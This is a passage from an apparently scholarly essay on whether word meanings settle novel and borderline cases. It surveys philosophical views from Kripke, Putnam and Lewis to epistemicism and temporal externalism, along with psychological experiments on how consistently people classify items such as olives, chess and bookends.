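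The idea of normal conditions is harder to apply to novel cases. Both groups of Wilson's islanders are sober and well rested when they give opposite answers about the aeroplane, so normal conditions in that sense don't decide between them. Counting only what they would say once fully informed sets a different condition, and choosing that condition may well be what produces the verdict. A requirement of reliability at least gives a sensible result for someone who calls a tomato a fruit six times in ten. On an account like Warren's, nothing about her settles whether her concept of fruit includes tomatoes.

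Kripke's main objection was that a disposition only concerns what the woman *will* say, while what she meant in the past is supposed to bear on what she *should* say now. If she is about to answer and wants to get it right, telling her what she is going to say gives her no reason to say it. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Almost all accept that words can apply correctly or incorrectly, but many deny that this creates any obligation.

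### What the world contributes

Putnam looked outside the speaker for what might settle a new case. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew modern chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about the stuff they called "water". Yet in a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam maintained that the word applied to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth "just as much" in 1750 as in 1950.

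If Putnam is right, a novel case can have an answer that nobody is disposed to give. If a traveller had brought a flask of XYZ to London in 1750, everyone there might have called it water, and they would have been wrong. Putnam relied on his own judgment about the story, but experimenters have since put similar cases to ordinary people.

The argument works only if the original samples have a single underlying nature. Kripke, who held a similar view of "gold", considered what would have happened if about half the samples had been one substance and half another. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or dropped the word. The same work raises a less exotic worry that all the samples might belong to several kinds at once, since every piece of gold is also a piece of metal. When someone points to a nugget and says "gold", something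 has to make the word apply to gold but not to copper. The natural reply is that the speaker had a particular kind of metal in mind, but Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes that true.

Lewis proposed a more general way for the world to settle new cases. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which Lewis would have considered much more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis held that when two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the one that assigns more natural properties to her words is correct. "Green" therefore means green and not grue. Addition is likewise a better interpretation than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it requires people to do one thing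 with small numbers and something else with large ones. So "addition can win by default", although someone could mean quaddition if she said so.

His argument for this started from a problem with every theory that relies on fit alone. An interpreter can give one of a person's beliefs an absurd content and then adjust the others so that her behaviour still makes sense. There are countless interpretations like this. Since our words do have fairly definite meanings, Lewis concluded that something besides fit must rule these interpretations out. He thought the advantage of natural properties was part of what it is for a thought to be about something, not a preference that human brains happen to have.

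Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both the colour of emeralds and a function on numbers. Critics also complain that people know what they mean by "+" without considering which functions are natural. Lewis's defenders can answer that he was explaining what makes it true that people mean addition, and that people need not know the explanation, just as they need not know chemistry to talk about water. It is still odd that people should be authorities on their own meaning if it depends partly on facts they have never thought about. Lewis's perfectly natural properties are also those of fundamental physics, and a definition of "cat" in terms of particles would be so long that it is hard to be sure it is shorter than the definitions of rival meanings. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, concludes that Lewis's own version of the view has implausible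 commitments and looks for a better one.

Even if Lewis is right about naturalness, it is much better at eliminating silly rules than at choosing between sensible ones. It explains why "sandwich" does not mean "sandwich until 2100 and soup afterwards". But people who argue about whether a burrito is a sandwich disagree over two sensible rules. One side thinks a sandwich needs separate pieces of bread, and the other thinks any bread around a filling will do. Chemistry can't settle the dispute either, because the clear cases of sandwiches have no hidden structure in common.

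In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, D'Ambrosio describes running into this problem with the word "manipulation". He had defined manipulative speech as a way of influencing people that is intentional and covertly uncooperative. Audiences told him he was wrong, but for different reasons, and he estimates that the literature contains perhaps twenty definitions. These classify ordinary cases the same way but differ on unusual ones, such as manipulating someone without intending to. He asked whether intentional manipulation is a more natural category than manipulation in general, and admits, "Frankly, I have no idea." He thinks English leaves a "cloud" of acceptable definitions.

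He takes the lack of agreement as evidence, since speakers who shared one definition should agree on what it is. This evidence is weak on its own, because people are bad at defining words they use well. But his critics also disagreed with him about which acts were manipulative, which is harder to explain if they had all already mastered a single correct definition.

### Answers that nobody can know

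An epistemicist would say that D'Ambrosio has found ignorance rather than a gap, because use has already fixed one correct way to draw every boundary. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* attributes this view of use to Williamson. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that when people hesitate, contradict each other or even agree that no clear verdict would be proper, epistemicists attribute these reactions to people not knowing where the boundaries are.

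Williamson's argument uses himself as the borderline case. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets it out in three steps.

1. The sentence "TW is thin" is either true or false.
2. We do not know that TW is thin, and we do not know that he is not thin.
3. So there is something we do not know.

Dorr points out that Williamson never considers rejecting the second step. Williamson expected opponents to reject the first, and he had an argument against them, which *Epistemic vagueness* traces to a 1992 paper. Suppose "TW is thin" is neither true nor false. If TW were thin, the sentence would be true, so he is not thin. If he were not thin, it would be false, so he is not not thin, which contradicts the first conclusion.

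Williamson also needed to explain why nobody can find the boundary. Suppose that men count as tall from exactly 1.8123 metres. If a few people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 1.8124 metres, and nobody would have noticed the difference. Someone who says "1.8123" is therefore right only by luck, which isn't knowledge. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that this kind of reasoning doesn't explain our ignorance and depends on a controversial assumption that Williamson did not justify. If Ray is right, there could still be a boundary, but Williamson would not have explained why nobody can find it.

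The three-step argument applies to giant cats as easily as to thin philosophers, but it is harder to accept that use fixes the answer for the cats. People have called men of every height tall or not tall, so a boundary might somehow emerge from all that use, but nobody has ever had to decide whether to call a creature like Waismann's a "cat". On Soames's island, an epistemicist would have to hold that the islanders had already fixed whether a shade nobody had seen was bluege, just by pointing at some coloured objects. She can insist that logic requires an answer, but she has no account of how the islanders fixed it.

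Supervaluationists also want to keep standard logic. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) credits Kit Fine with setting out their theory thoroughly in 1975. They count a statement as true if it holds on every acceptable sharpening, or way of making its vague words precise. A ham sandwich is a sandwich on every acceptable sharpening of the word. A burrito is one on some sharpenings but not others, so the question has no determinate answer, although it is still true that a burrito either is or is not a sandwich. Supervaluationists can also avoid Williamson's contradiction by rejecting his assumption that if "TW is thin" is not true, then TW is not thin. They reply that TW may be thin on some sharpenings, which is not enough to make the sentence true.

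Supervaluationists have to say which sharpenings are acceptable. A sharpening of "tall" that starts at three metres is obviously unacceptable, but there seems to be no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable starting points. Many accept this and treat "acceptable" as vague too. The drawback is that it can be indeterminate whether a case is indeterminate.

Watching people talk will not decide between the two theories, since both lead one to expect that speakers will hesitate over burritos.

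### What people go on to say

Henry Jackman suggests that a community's later use of a word helps to fix what the word meant before, a view philosophers call temporal externalism. Many ordinary descriptions also depend on later events, without those events changing the past. A goal in the tenth minute of a football match may be the winning goal only because of what happens in the next eighty, though the kick itself stays the same.

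In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman starts from how we describe earlier speakers. We say that people in 1750 meant H<sub>2</sub>O by "water", although nothing they had said or done by then could make their meaning that definite. He argues that if we are right, either later use also helps determine what they meant or meaning does not depend on use at all, and he prefers the first option. He therefore rejects the assumption, which Jackman (2020) notes was widespread for much of the last century, that how people use a word at a given time determines what it means at that time.

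Wilson's islanders fit this view well. When those who saw the plane come down discover that it is a machine, they conclude that not all birds are alive, and they take themselves to have meant "flying thing" all along. A temporal externalist can agree with them without treating every change in a word's use this way. The word "gay", for example, changed its meaning in the twentieth century, and its later users do not think they are correcting earlier speakers who called cheerful people gay.

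Those who find the wreck are equally sure of their usage, so temporal externalism implies that what the islanders meant last year depends on where a pilot happened to crash this year. Many people find that absurd because they assume that what they mean now cannot depend on what strangers will do later. Temporal externalists can point out that Putnam's speakers in 1750 did not fully know what they meant by "water" either, since it depended on undiscovered chemistry. But that chemistry already existed in 1750, whereas the islanders' later use of "bird" does not exist until the plane arrives.

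Reinikainen (2022), in *Meaning in time*, applies temporal externalism, the view that later use helps determine what a word means now, to Kripke's sceptical paradox, which he regards as insoluble only for theories of a certain kind. But later use alone will not stop the sceptic. Humans will only ever do finitely many sums, so he can define another quus that departs from addition only after the last of them. Later use helps more in cases such as "bird", where the choice is between two ordinary rules and the community comes to follow one of them. If the community dies out before any aeroplane arrives, later use cannot supply an answer.

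| View | Does a new case already have an answer? | What fixes it? | Could an experiment on people reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's sceptic | No, and neither does any familiar case | Nothing | No |
| Dispositionalism | Yes, if people would answer reliably | What they would say in suitable conditions | Yes, if researchers can agree on the conditions and create them |
| Putnam and Kripke on natural kinds | Yes, if the samples share one relevant nature | That nature | No, although it might show which words people use in this way |
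| Lewis on naturalness | Yes, if one candidate does best on fit and naturalness together | Use and naturalness | Only the part that depends on use |
| Epistemicism | Yes, always | Use, in a way nobody can trace | No |
| Supervaluationism | Only if all acceptable sharpenings agree | Use and the facts of the case | In part, by finding which sharpenings speakers reject |
| Temporal externalism | Yes, if the community later settles it in the right way | Earlier and later use together | Not at the time |

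## Asking people twice about the same borderline case

If a woman's dispositions settle whether her word "fruit" covers olives, she should give the same answer whenever someone asks her under similar conditions. Psychologists can check this by asking her again later. One of the most influential early experiments on borderline cases is better known for another result, that people move gradually from one word to another.

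In 1973 the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels that ranged from cup-shaped to bowl-shaped and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everybody switched. When he asked people to imagine the vessels full of mashed potatoes, they were more likely to say "bowl". Labov complained, in a passage quoted in *Word Meanings*, that words shift and "the objects to which they must be applied shift with even greater rapidity".

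Labov nevertheless worked out a mathematical definition of "cup", as Brett Laybutt recounts in an essay quoted by Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017). A round container is a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width differs from 1 by no more than *r*<sub>b</sub>, where *r*<sub>b</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + … Each α is positive if the container has a particular feature, such as a single handle or a use for hot drinks, and zero if it does not. If a handle adds 0.2 and hot drinks add 0.3, a vessel with a handle is a cup when its ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, but if people also drink coffee from it, the range widens to between 0.5 and 1.5. A vessel can therefore stop being a cup when someone uses it for something else.

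The percentage of people who say "cup" at each width does not show whether any of them would change their answer a month later. McCloskey and Glucksberg tested for such changes by having thirty Princeton students judge 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and then judge them all again about four weeks later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10.

The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, which had middling typicality, and many changed their answers about such items between sessions. Over the whole list, they repeated about 88 per cent of their answers. Researchers who later used a similar procedure with other students found that they repeated about 82 per cent of their answers to items in the middle of the scale. People therefore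 often changed their answers about borderline items, but most of their answers stayed the same.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these items. For 324 of them, between 5 and 95 per cent of the answers were "yes". The share of such items depends on which items were put on the lists, so it does not estimate how often people meet borderline cases in daily life. Hampton's main finding was that typicality predicted the answers well. After he adjusted for differences between the categories, it accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how often people said "yes".

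The exceptions suggest that people were not relying on typicality alone. They accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than the ratings predicted, perhaps because they knew something about the botanical definition. They accepted refrigerators as furniture less often than predicted, and Hampton suspects many of them thought of refrigerators as appliances.

People also vary when they choose the examples themselves. In a 1984 study, Bellezza asked people to list members of various categories, and again a week later. The consistency between a person's two lists was 0.69, compared with 0.44 between different people's lists.

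### Letting people say they are unsure

Yes-or-no questions may make people seem to change their minds more than they do. Someone who knows that she has no idea whether an olive is a fruit has to guess, and she may guess differently next time. If "unsure" were an option, she could choose it both times. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012), whose title alludes to Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "known unknowns", tested whether offering this option makes people more consistent.

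In their first experiment, 32 students in London judged 150 statements and judged them again a week later. Fifty were about category membership ("An olive is a fruit"), fifty about general knowledge ("The Uruguayan flag has red in it") and fifty about the student's own life ("My blood group is AB"). Half the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others could say that they were 100 per cent sure a statement was true, 100 per cent sure it was false, or not 100 per cent sure either way.

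People with three options have more ways to change their answer, so a simple count of repeated answers would have been unfair to them. Hampton and colleagues instead grouped the answers in two ways, separating "sure it's true" from the other two options and then "sure it's false" from the other two. They counted how often people's answers stayed in the same group each time and averaged the results.

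Letting people say they were unsure raised their consistency on general knowledge from 82 to 90 per cent, but on category membership consistency was 82 per cent without the option and 81 per cent with it. Because their conclusion depended on finding no difference, the researchers repeated the category test on a larger scale, with 132 items and 62 students who returned after two weeks. Consistency in the two groups was 83.2 and 83.6 per cent. The experiment had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points, so the option is unlikely to have had much effect.

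A third experiment, with 44 students, used new general knowledge statements along with personal beliefs and aspirations. Its figures in the table come from rounded percentages and may be off by a point.

| Kind of statement | Consistency with two options | Consistency with three options | "Unsure" answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership, first experiment | 82% | 81% | 54% |
| Category membership, larger replication | 83.2% | 83.6% | 54% |
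| General knowledge, first experiment | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| General knowledge, third experiment | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| The student's own life | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Personal beliefs | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Aspirations | 91% | 89% | 58% |

The last column explains much of the pattern. Students who did not know about Uruguay's flag usually still said so a week later, but nearly half of those who were unsure about olives were sure the next time. Definite answers also changed. In the larger replication, about 7 per cent of "definitely yes" and "definitely no" answers had switched to the opposite extreme two weeks later. Lawrence Barsalou had reported similar reversals in 1987. People sometimes judged an item most typical of a category one week and least typical a week or two later.

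Part of the advantage for general knowledge could have been an artefact of the scoring. If people are rarely sure that a statement is true, their answers will usually be classed as "not sure it's true" both times, which counts as consistency. Hampton and colleagues allowed for this statistically in the third experiment, and the difference between kinds of statement remained. It also appeared in a fourth experiment, in which forty students used a four-point scale from "100% sure it's true" to "100% sure it's false".

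### Why a stricter standard does not help

Hampton and colleagues had expected the category result because of the threshold model, which they credit to Hampton (2007), *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*. According to this model, people compare an olive with a prototype, an idealized fruit that has the features they associate with fruit. They add up the similarities, giving more weight to important features, and say "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Both the total and the threshold vary a little from one occasion to the next, so an item close to the threshold may pass on Monday and fail on Friday.

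If people can also say "unsure", they need two thresholds. They answer "definitely yes" for items above the upper threshold, "definitely no" for items below the lower one, and "unsure" for those in between. But the variation remains, and some items lie close to the new thresholds. A person who used to waver between "yes" and "no" about whether coconuts are fruit may now waver between "definitely yes" and "unsure".

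Hampton and colleagues compare this to a jury. In an English criminal trial, jurors may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. In a civil case, they decide which side has the better argument. The criminal standard is higher, but jurors don't find it any easier to tell whether the evidence meets it.

For general knowledge, Hampton and colleagues borrow a two-stage account that Glucksberg and McCloskey published in 1981. People first search their memories for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they can quickly say that they don't know, and they will probably find nothing next week either. If they find something, they have to weigh it, which makes their answers unstable. People can nearly always remember something relevant about olives, such as seeing them on trees or not seeing them in fruit salads.

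This account predicts that people will consistently answer "unsure" to some category questions. Hampton and colleagues suggest asking whether a euglena is an animal, because most people have never heard of this single-celled organism. They did not test this, but they mention two unpublished studies, one on the meanings of unfamiliar words and one on events in a short video, in which an "unsure" option did make answers more consistent.

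### Ignorance that people do not notice

An epistemicist thinks that olives either are or are not fruit and that people who waver don't know which. If this ignorance were like not knowing what is on Uruguay's flag, we would expect people to notice it and say "unsure" each time they are asked. They don't, and Hampton and colleagues argue that anyone who explains borderline cases by ignorance must also explain why people seem unaware of it.

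An epistemicist can accept this without giving up her theory, since people can be ignorant without noticing. The statements about the students' own lives support her. A student's blood group and whether she has a brother do not depend on what she remembers or how she feels when she answers. Yet the option to answer "unsure" did not improve consistency on these statements either, so a lack of stable "unsure" answers is not a sign that there is no fact to be unsure about.

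The result is just as awkward for someone who thinks that olives are neither determinately fruit nor determinately not. If the students could detect that nothing settled the question, they could have said "unsure" both times. A student might also choose "not 100% sure either way" because she thinks she has forgotten the answer or because she thinks there is none. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot reliably sort clear cases from unclear ones, but it does not show why the unclear ones are unclear.

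Hampton and colleagues also see a problem for supervaluationism, at least for the version Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee published in 1995, which they say requires the edges of the borderline region to be less vague than the original boundary. People were no more consistent in judging what is definitely a fruit than in judging what is a fruit, which suggests that the edges are just as vague. But many supervaluationists already treat "acceptable" as vague, so this result would not surprise them.

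### Seven rounds of the same questions

With only two answers from each person, a researcher cannot tell someone who leans strongly towards "yes" and had one lapse from someone who is evenly divided. In *The construction of categorization judgments*, Koriat and Sorka (2015) therefore asked 33 students the same 100 questions seven times, four times on one day and three times a week later. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a computer recorded how long they took to answer.

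In the first round, an average of 79 per cent of the students gave the majority answer to a question. All 33 agreed on 15 of the questions, while on the most divisive they split almost evenly. In the later rounds, the students repeated their first-round answers 89 per cent of the time. The questions on which they most often changed their minds were mostly those on which they disagreed with each other.

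Students' confidence and speed varied with the answer they gave as well as with the question. On questions that divided the group, students who gave the majority answer had an average confidence of 85 and took 4.3 seconds, while those in the minority averaged 75 and took 5.2 seconds. When a student's own answers to a question varied, she was also faster and more confident when she gave her usual answer, with an average confidence of 74 compared with 63 for the other answer.

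Students were already more confident in the first round about the answers they would go on to repeat more often, so the difference didn't arise simply from repeating an answer. Their average confidence was 86 in first answers that they later repeated at least three times, and 62 in those that they repeated twice or less. Still, even people who said they were 100 per cent confident sometimes changed their answer later.

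### A handful of considerations at a time

Koriat and Sorka think that people usually work out their answer when asked, rather than retrieve a stored one. To see what considerations might go into an answer, they had nine people list some for and against several answers. On whether an egg is an animal, people noted that eggs contain DNA and that strict vegans won't eat them, but also that eggs can't breathe and that Jewish dietary law treats them as neither meat nor milk. A person with seconds to decide will think of only a few of these considerations, and perhaps different ones next time.

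Their model makes this precise for a question such as whether a coconut is a fruit.

1. People with similar backgrounds share a large pool of considerations about coconuts. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pool favours "yes".
2. Each time someone asks, a person draws up to seven considerations from the pool at random.
3. She gives the answer that most of them favour. If three in a row point the same way, she stops early and gives that answer.
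4. Her confidence depends on how well the considerations she drew agree with one another, and her speed on how few she needed.

If 70 per cent of the considerations in the pool favour "yes", a person answers "yes" about 87 per cent of the time, because the majority of seven draws usually matches the majority of the pool. If nobody stopped early, a person would have a 0.329 chance of drawing at least six considerations that favour "yes", but only a 0.004 chance of drawing at least six that favour "no". With early stopping, about two in five "yes" answers rest on three considerations that all agree, compared with about one in five "no" answers. People who say "no" therefore have more mixed evidence on average, so the model predicts that they will be slower and less confident.

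In the threshold model, people waver because a coconut seems more similar to the prototype at some times than at others, and because their threshold shifts. Koriat and Sorka think their own explanation is more principled, since anyone who draws small samples from a mixed pool will sometimes get different results, even if nothing else changes. They also doubt that rival models can explain why confidence depends on which answer a person gives.

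A noisy threshold can explain that too, if people are more confident about items further from the threshold. Suppose an item's similarity to the prototype averages one unit above the threshold and varies between occasions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A person will then say "yes" about 84 per cent of the time. When she does, the item's similarity will be about 1.3 units above the threshold on average, but when she says "no", it will be only about 0.5 units below. She will therefore be less confident in her rarer answer, as Koriat and Sorka found.

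Koriat and Sorka's model has trouble explaining clear negatives. People are sure that a chicken is not a fruit, but it is odd to suppose that they share a pool of considerations against it, and Koriat and Sorka admit they don't know how evidence for a "no" builds up in such cases.

The students repeated their answers 89 per cent of the time, which also suggests that people do not all draw from quite the same pool. If they did, and drew afresh each time, they would repeat themselves only as often as they agreed with each other. For a question on which 79 per cent say "yes", that would be 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67 per cent of the time. This figure differs from question to question but never exceeds the share who gave the majority answer, so the average could not have been above 79 per cent.

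Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, especially during the four rounds on the first day. Memory is less likely to explain the repeated answers to one item in Hampton and colleagues' replication, which had a gap of two weeks. Asked whether chess is a sport, students answered "no" 58 per cent of the time. If they had all drawn their answers afresh from one pool, they would have repeated themselves about 51 per cent of the time, but they did so 83 per cent of the time. Many evidently had a lasting view about chess that other students did not share. Koriat and Sorka can allow for this because they claim only that the pool is largely shared.

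In both models, a person has only a tendency to answer one way or the other before anyone asks her about coconuts. The tendency depends on the balance of considerations in the pool in one model, and on how far coconuts usually are from the threshold in the other. Treating her more frequent answer as the one she really holds seems fair if she gives it nine times in ten, but arbitrary if she gives it 51 times in a hundred.

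### How context changes the answer

A different situation may bring different considerations to mind. Koriat and Sorka chose ten questions that had divided people and wrote two short passages for each, one meant to encourage the usual answer and the other the unusual one. Thirty-six students read a passage, imagined themselves in the situation it described, and answered the question. They later read the other passage and answered the same question again.

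The students gave the unusual answer 42 per cent of the time after the first kind of passage and 64 per cent after the second. The majority answer reversed on whether dancing is a sport, whether fishing is a sport and whether architecture is a science. After passages that encouraged the unusual answer, students who gave it were also more confident (83) than those who gave the usual one (72). Barsalou had earlier found that people also ranked the typicality of vehicles and foods differently when he asked them to take the point of view of a suburban housewife or a farmer.

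It is hard to settle whether dancing is a sport by finding out what people would say, because that depends on what they have just read. One response is that "sport" has a definite meaning in each context, and that people seem to waver only because experimenters don't give them a context. If so, people who are given a context should agree with each other more.

Koriat and Sorka found little sign of this. Answers went against the majority 24 per cent of the time after passages that encouraged the unusual answer, 31 per cent after the other passages, and 32 per cent with no passage. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Earlier work they cite also failed to show that a clear context reduces disagreement.

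Their model offers a reason. If 70 per cent of the considerations about coconuts favour "yes", 87 per cent of people will say "yes". If people then hear a story that makes coconuts seem less like fruit, they will agree more than before only if over 70 per cent of the considerations they now think of favour "no", and a weaker story will leave them more divided.

### Familiar things and unforeseen ones

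The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and the items were things such as olives, bookends and chess, which they had known about for years and had had plenty of chances to hear other people classify. No item was anything like Waismann's giant cat. The results therefore concern borderline cases in general, and they apply to novel cases only by inference.

Hampton and colleagues' account suggests that how consistently people answer depends on the way in which a case is new. People who know nothing about a thing, as with the euglena, may say "unsure" each time they are asked. But someone who hears about the giant cat knows a good deal that is relevant, including that it purrs, that it once looked like any other cat, and that no cat has ever been that size. She can construct an answer from what she knows, but if the considerations are evenly balanced, she may well construct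 a different one next week. She would also have no earlier answer to remember and no established usage to follow, which might make her less consistent about the giant cat than about olives.

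## Whether people who disagree have different concepts

Most of the London students who disagreed about whether chess is a sport gave the same answer two weeks later. The two sides may be using the word "sport" for different concepts, each fairly firm. Or they may share one fuzzy concept and disagree about something else, such as how much exertion a sport requires or how tiring chess is.

If people who disagree about chess are using two firm concepts, each concept settles whether chess falls under it, and a survey only counts how many people have each one. If they share one fuzzy concept, there may be no definite answer, however confident they are.

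People can also share a concept while understanding it differently. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, borrow the philosopher Tyler Burge's word "conception" for a person's private understanding of a concept, which may be incomplete or mistaken. In Burge's best-known example, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. If he had been using a private concept that covered thighs, he would have had nothing to correct. The example is less helpful for deciding whether chess is a sport, because no expert has the doctor's authority over the word "sport". Psychologists measure conceptions, so finding that conceptions vary does not prove that people have different concepts in Burge's sense.

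### Counting the variants of "finch"

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 American online workers and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each worker was assigned one word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Workers saw every question twice in the session and gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at only 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent depending on the word.

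These last figures cannot be simple rates of agreement. Two random members of a large group agree on a two-option question at least half the time, so no word could have averaged 33 per cent. The figures may be correlations or something similar, and if so, comparing them with the 88 per cent is misleading. Better evidence that people differ comes from a statistical model that sorts them into groups without using these figures.

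1. The model represents each person's 36 answers as a string of zeros and ones.
2. It assumes that people belong to an unknown number of groups, and that members of a group share the same tendency on each question. Marti and colleagues set the amount of random noise so that two answers from the same tendency would match 88 per cent of the time, as the workers' repeated answers did.
3. A computer puts everyone in one group, then takes people out one by one and reassigns them. A person is more likely to join a group if it is large and its members answered as she did. To keep groups from multiplying needlessly, the model gives the hundredth person only a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new group before it considers her answers.
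4. The computer repeats this hundreds of times and looks for the most probable grouping.

With up to a hundred people per word, the model estimated 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The estimated probability that everyone belonged to a single group was almost zero.

A sample of a hundred people will miss rare groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecologists, who face the same problem when they trap animals. If an ecologist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't caught at all. The basic formula is

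*S* = *S*<sub>obs</sub> + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>),

where *S*<sub>obs</sub> is the number of groups in the sample, *n* is the number of people, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of groups with exactly one and exactly two members. Suppose a hundred people fall into ten groups, four of which have one member and two of which have two. The formula adds 0.99 × 16/4, or about 4, for an estimated total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version that also considers groups of three and four. Their estimates ran from about 5 to 50 variants per word, which they summarize as at least ten to thirty.

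The estimate depends heavily on the one-person groups, because the formula squares their number. Someone who clicks carelessly may resemble nobody else and so form a group alone. The model allows for noise, but it assumes that everyone is as reliable as the average worker, and Marti and colleagues excluded nobody from the analysis. But they point out that 36 questions about ten animals are a coarse test, and that more questions might have revealed more variants. The evidence for more than one variant is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

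The workers also guessed how many people out of a hundred would agree with each answer. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true share was near zero or near 80 per cent. Their guesses rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave. People who gave very unusual answers therefore typically believed they were in the majority.

### What people associate with a word and what they include under it

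Two people can agree about which animals are penguins but disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, perhaps because one is thinking of feathers and the other of swimming. The study's model estimated more variants for politicians' names than for animal words, even though "Abraham Lincoln" refers to one man and people who think of him differently don't disagree about who he was. The number of variants evidently does not measure disagreement about a word's extension.

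In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues had 1,000 people say whether adjectives such as "slippery" and "graceful" applied to the same animals and politicians. This experiment did not test extension either. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but opinions differed on whether they are graceful. The number of groups was similar to that in the first experiment. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

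The similarity and feature results would still bear on extension if people who associate different things with a word also apply it to different things. Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, tested whether they do, using categories such as sports and fish. Students rated how typical items were of each category and how important features were for belonging to it. On both tasks, students' ratings correlated more strongly with their own ratings from two weeks earlier (about 0.6) than with other students' ratings (about 0.35).

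Hampton and Passanisi then compared every pair of students. If two students agree unusually well about which sports are typical, they should also agree unusually well about which features matter in a sport. To test this, the researchers correlated the pairs' similarity on one task with their similarity on the other. As a baseline, they also correlated similarity across different categories, such as the typicality of fish and the features of sports. A careless student will look unlike everyone else in every category, which produces a small correlation unrelated to concepts.

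| Sample | Correlation within the same category | Correlation between different categories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students in Sicily | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 29 students in Sicily | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 28 students in Sicily | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| 23 students in Sicily, ranking instead of rating | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 25 students in London | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The correlation within a category was not significantly higher than the baseline in any of the samples. The London sample, from around 1985, comes closest to testing extension, because those students also judged whether each item belonged to the category, and the lists included borderline items, such as surfboards in the list for vehicles.

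Noise in the ratings does not explain the result. In the first sample, the pairs' similarity scores had reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.49, so a perfect match between the tasks would have produced a correlation of about √(0.43 × 0.49) = 0.46. A more serious worry is that the researchers may have listed the wrong features, because their twelve vegetable features barely predicted which vegetables on the list people found typical. But their fish features predicted typicality very well (0.90), and the correlations for fish in the first three samples were still only 0.07 to 0.14.

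Hampton and Passanisi suggest that people use different knowledge when they decide what belongs to a category and when they say which of its features matter. Someone might count darts as a sport because it reminds her of billiards, but answer "physical exertion" from her general beliefs about sport when asked which features matter. If so, asking her what sport is about would tell an interviewer little about how her list of sports differs from other people's.

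Durstewitz and Buehler found more of a connection. They asked 125 people to write short definitions and used a language model to turn each definition into a point in a mathematical space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They used these points to predict the same people's judgments about what the concepts covered, and were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, and no method could have exceeded about 89 per cent because people were inconsistent in their own judgments.

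This does not contradict the earlier result, because a stranger's definition of "fruit" would presumably also predict a person's answers better than guessing. Hampton and Passanisi asked whether people who differ on one task differ in a matching way on the other. The 63 per cent figure would be relevant to that question only if people's own definitions predicted their answers better than other people's definitions did.

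### Different criteria and different strictness

A more direct way to study extension is to start from people's yes-or-no answers about membership. Verheyen and Storms did this with their 250 Belgian students. In their model, each group of people has its own ordering of the items, from those that meet its criteria worst to those that meet them best. Within a group, everyone uses the same ordering but may be more or less strict. The chance that a person says "yes" to an item is

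1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−α(β − θ)</sup>),

where β is the item's position in her group's ordering, θ is her personal cut-off, and α determines how sharply her answers change near the cut-off. An item exactly at her cut-off has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes". With α = 1, an item one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance.

One ordering was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture. People who disagreed about what counts as fruit seem to have used the same criteria and differed only in how strictly they applied them. Sports, tools, fish and insects needed two orderings, and sciences needed three. The students divided almost evenly over sports. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80 per cent of the time but hiking only about 40 per cent, and the other group did the reverse. About four fifths of the students thought whales were more likely to be fish than oysters were, while the rest,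 who may have been thinking of seafood, thought oysters were more likely.

The groups still had much in common. The two orderings of sports correlated at 0.91, and even the two orderings of fish correlated at 0.73. Verheyen and Storms caution that the groups might share one understanding of a category and emphasize different parts of it. They add that their method tends to find separate groups even if people vary along a continuum. The method that produced the ten to thirty variants probably does too.

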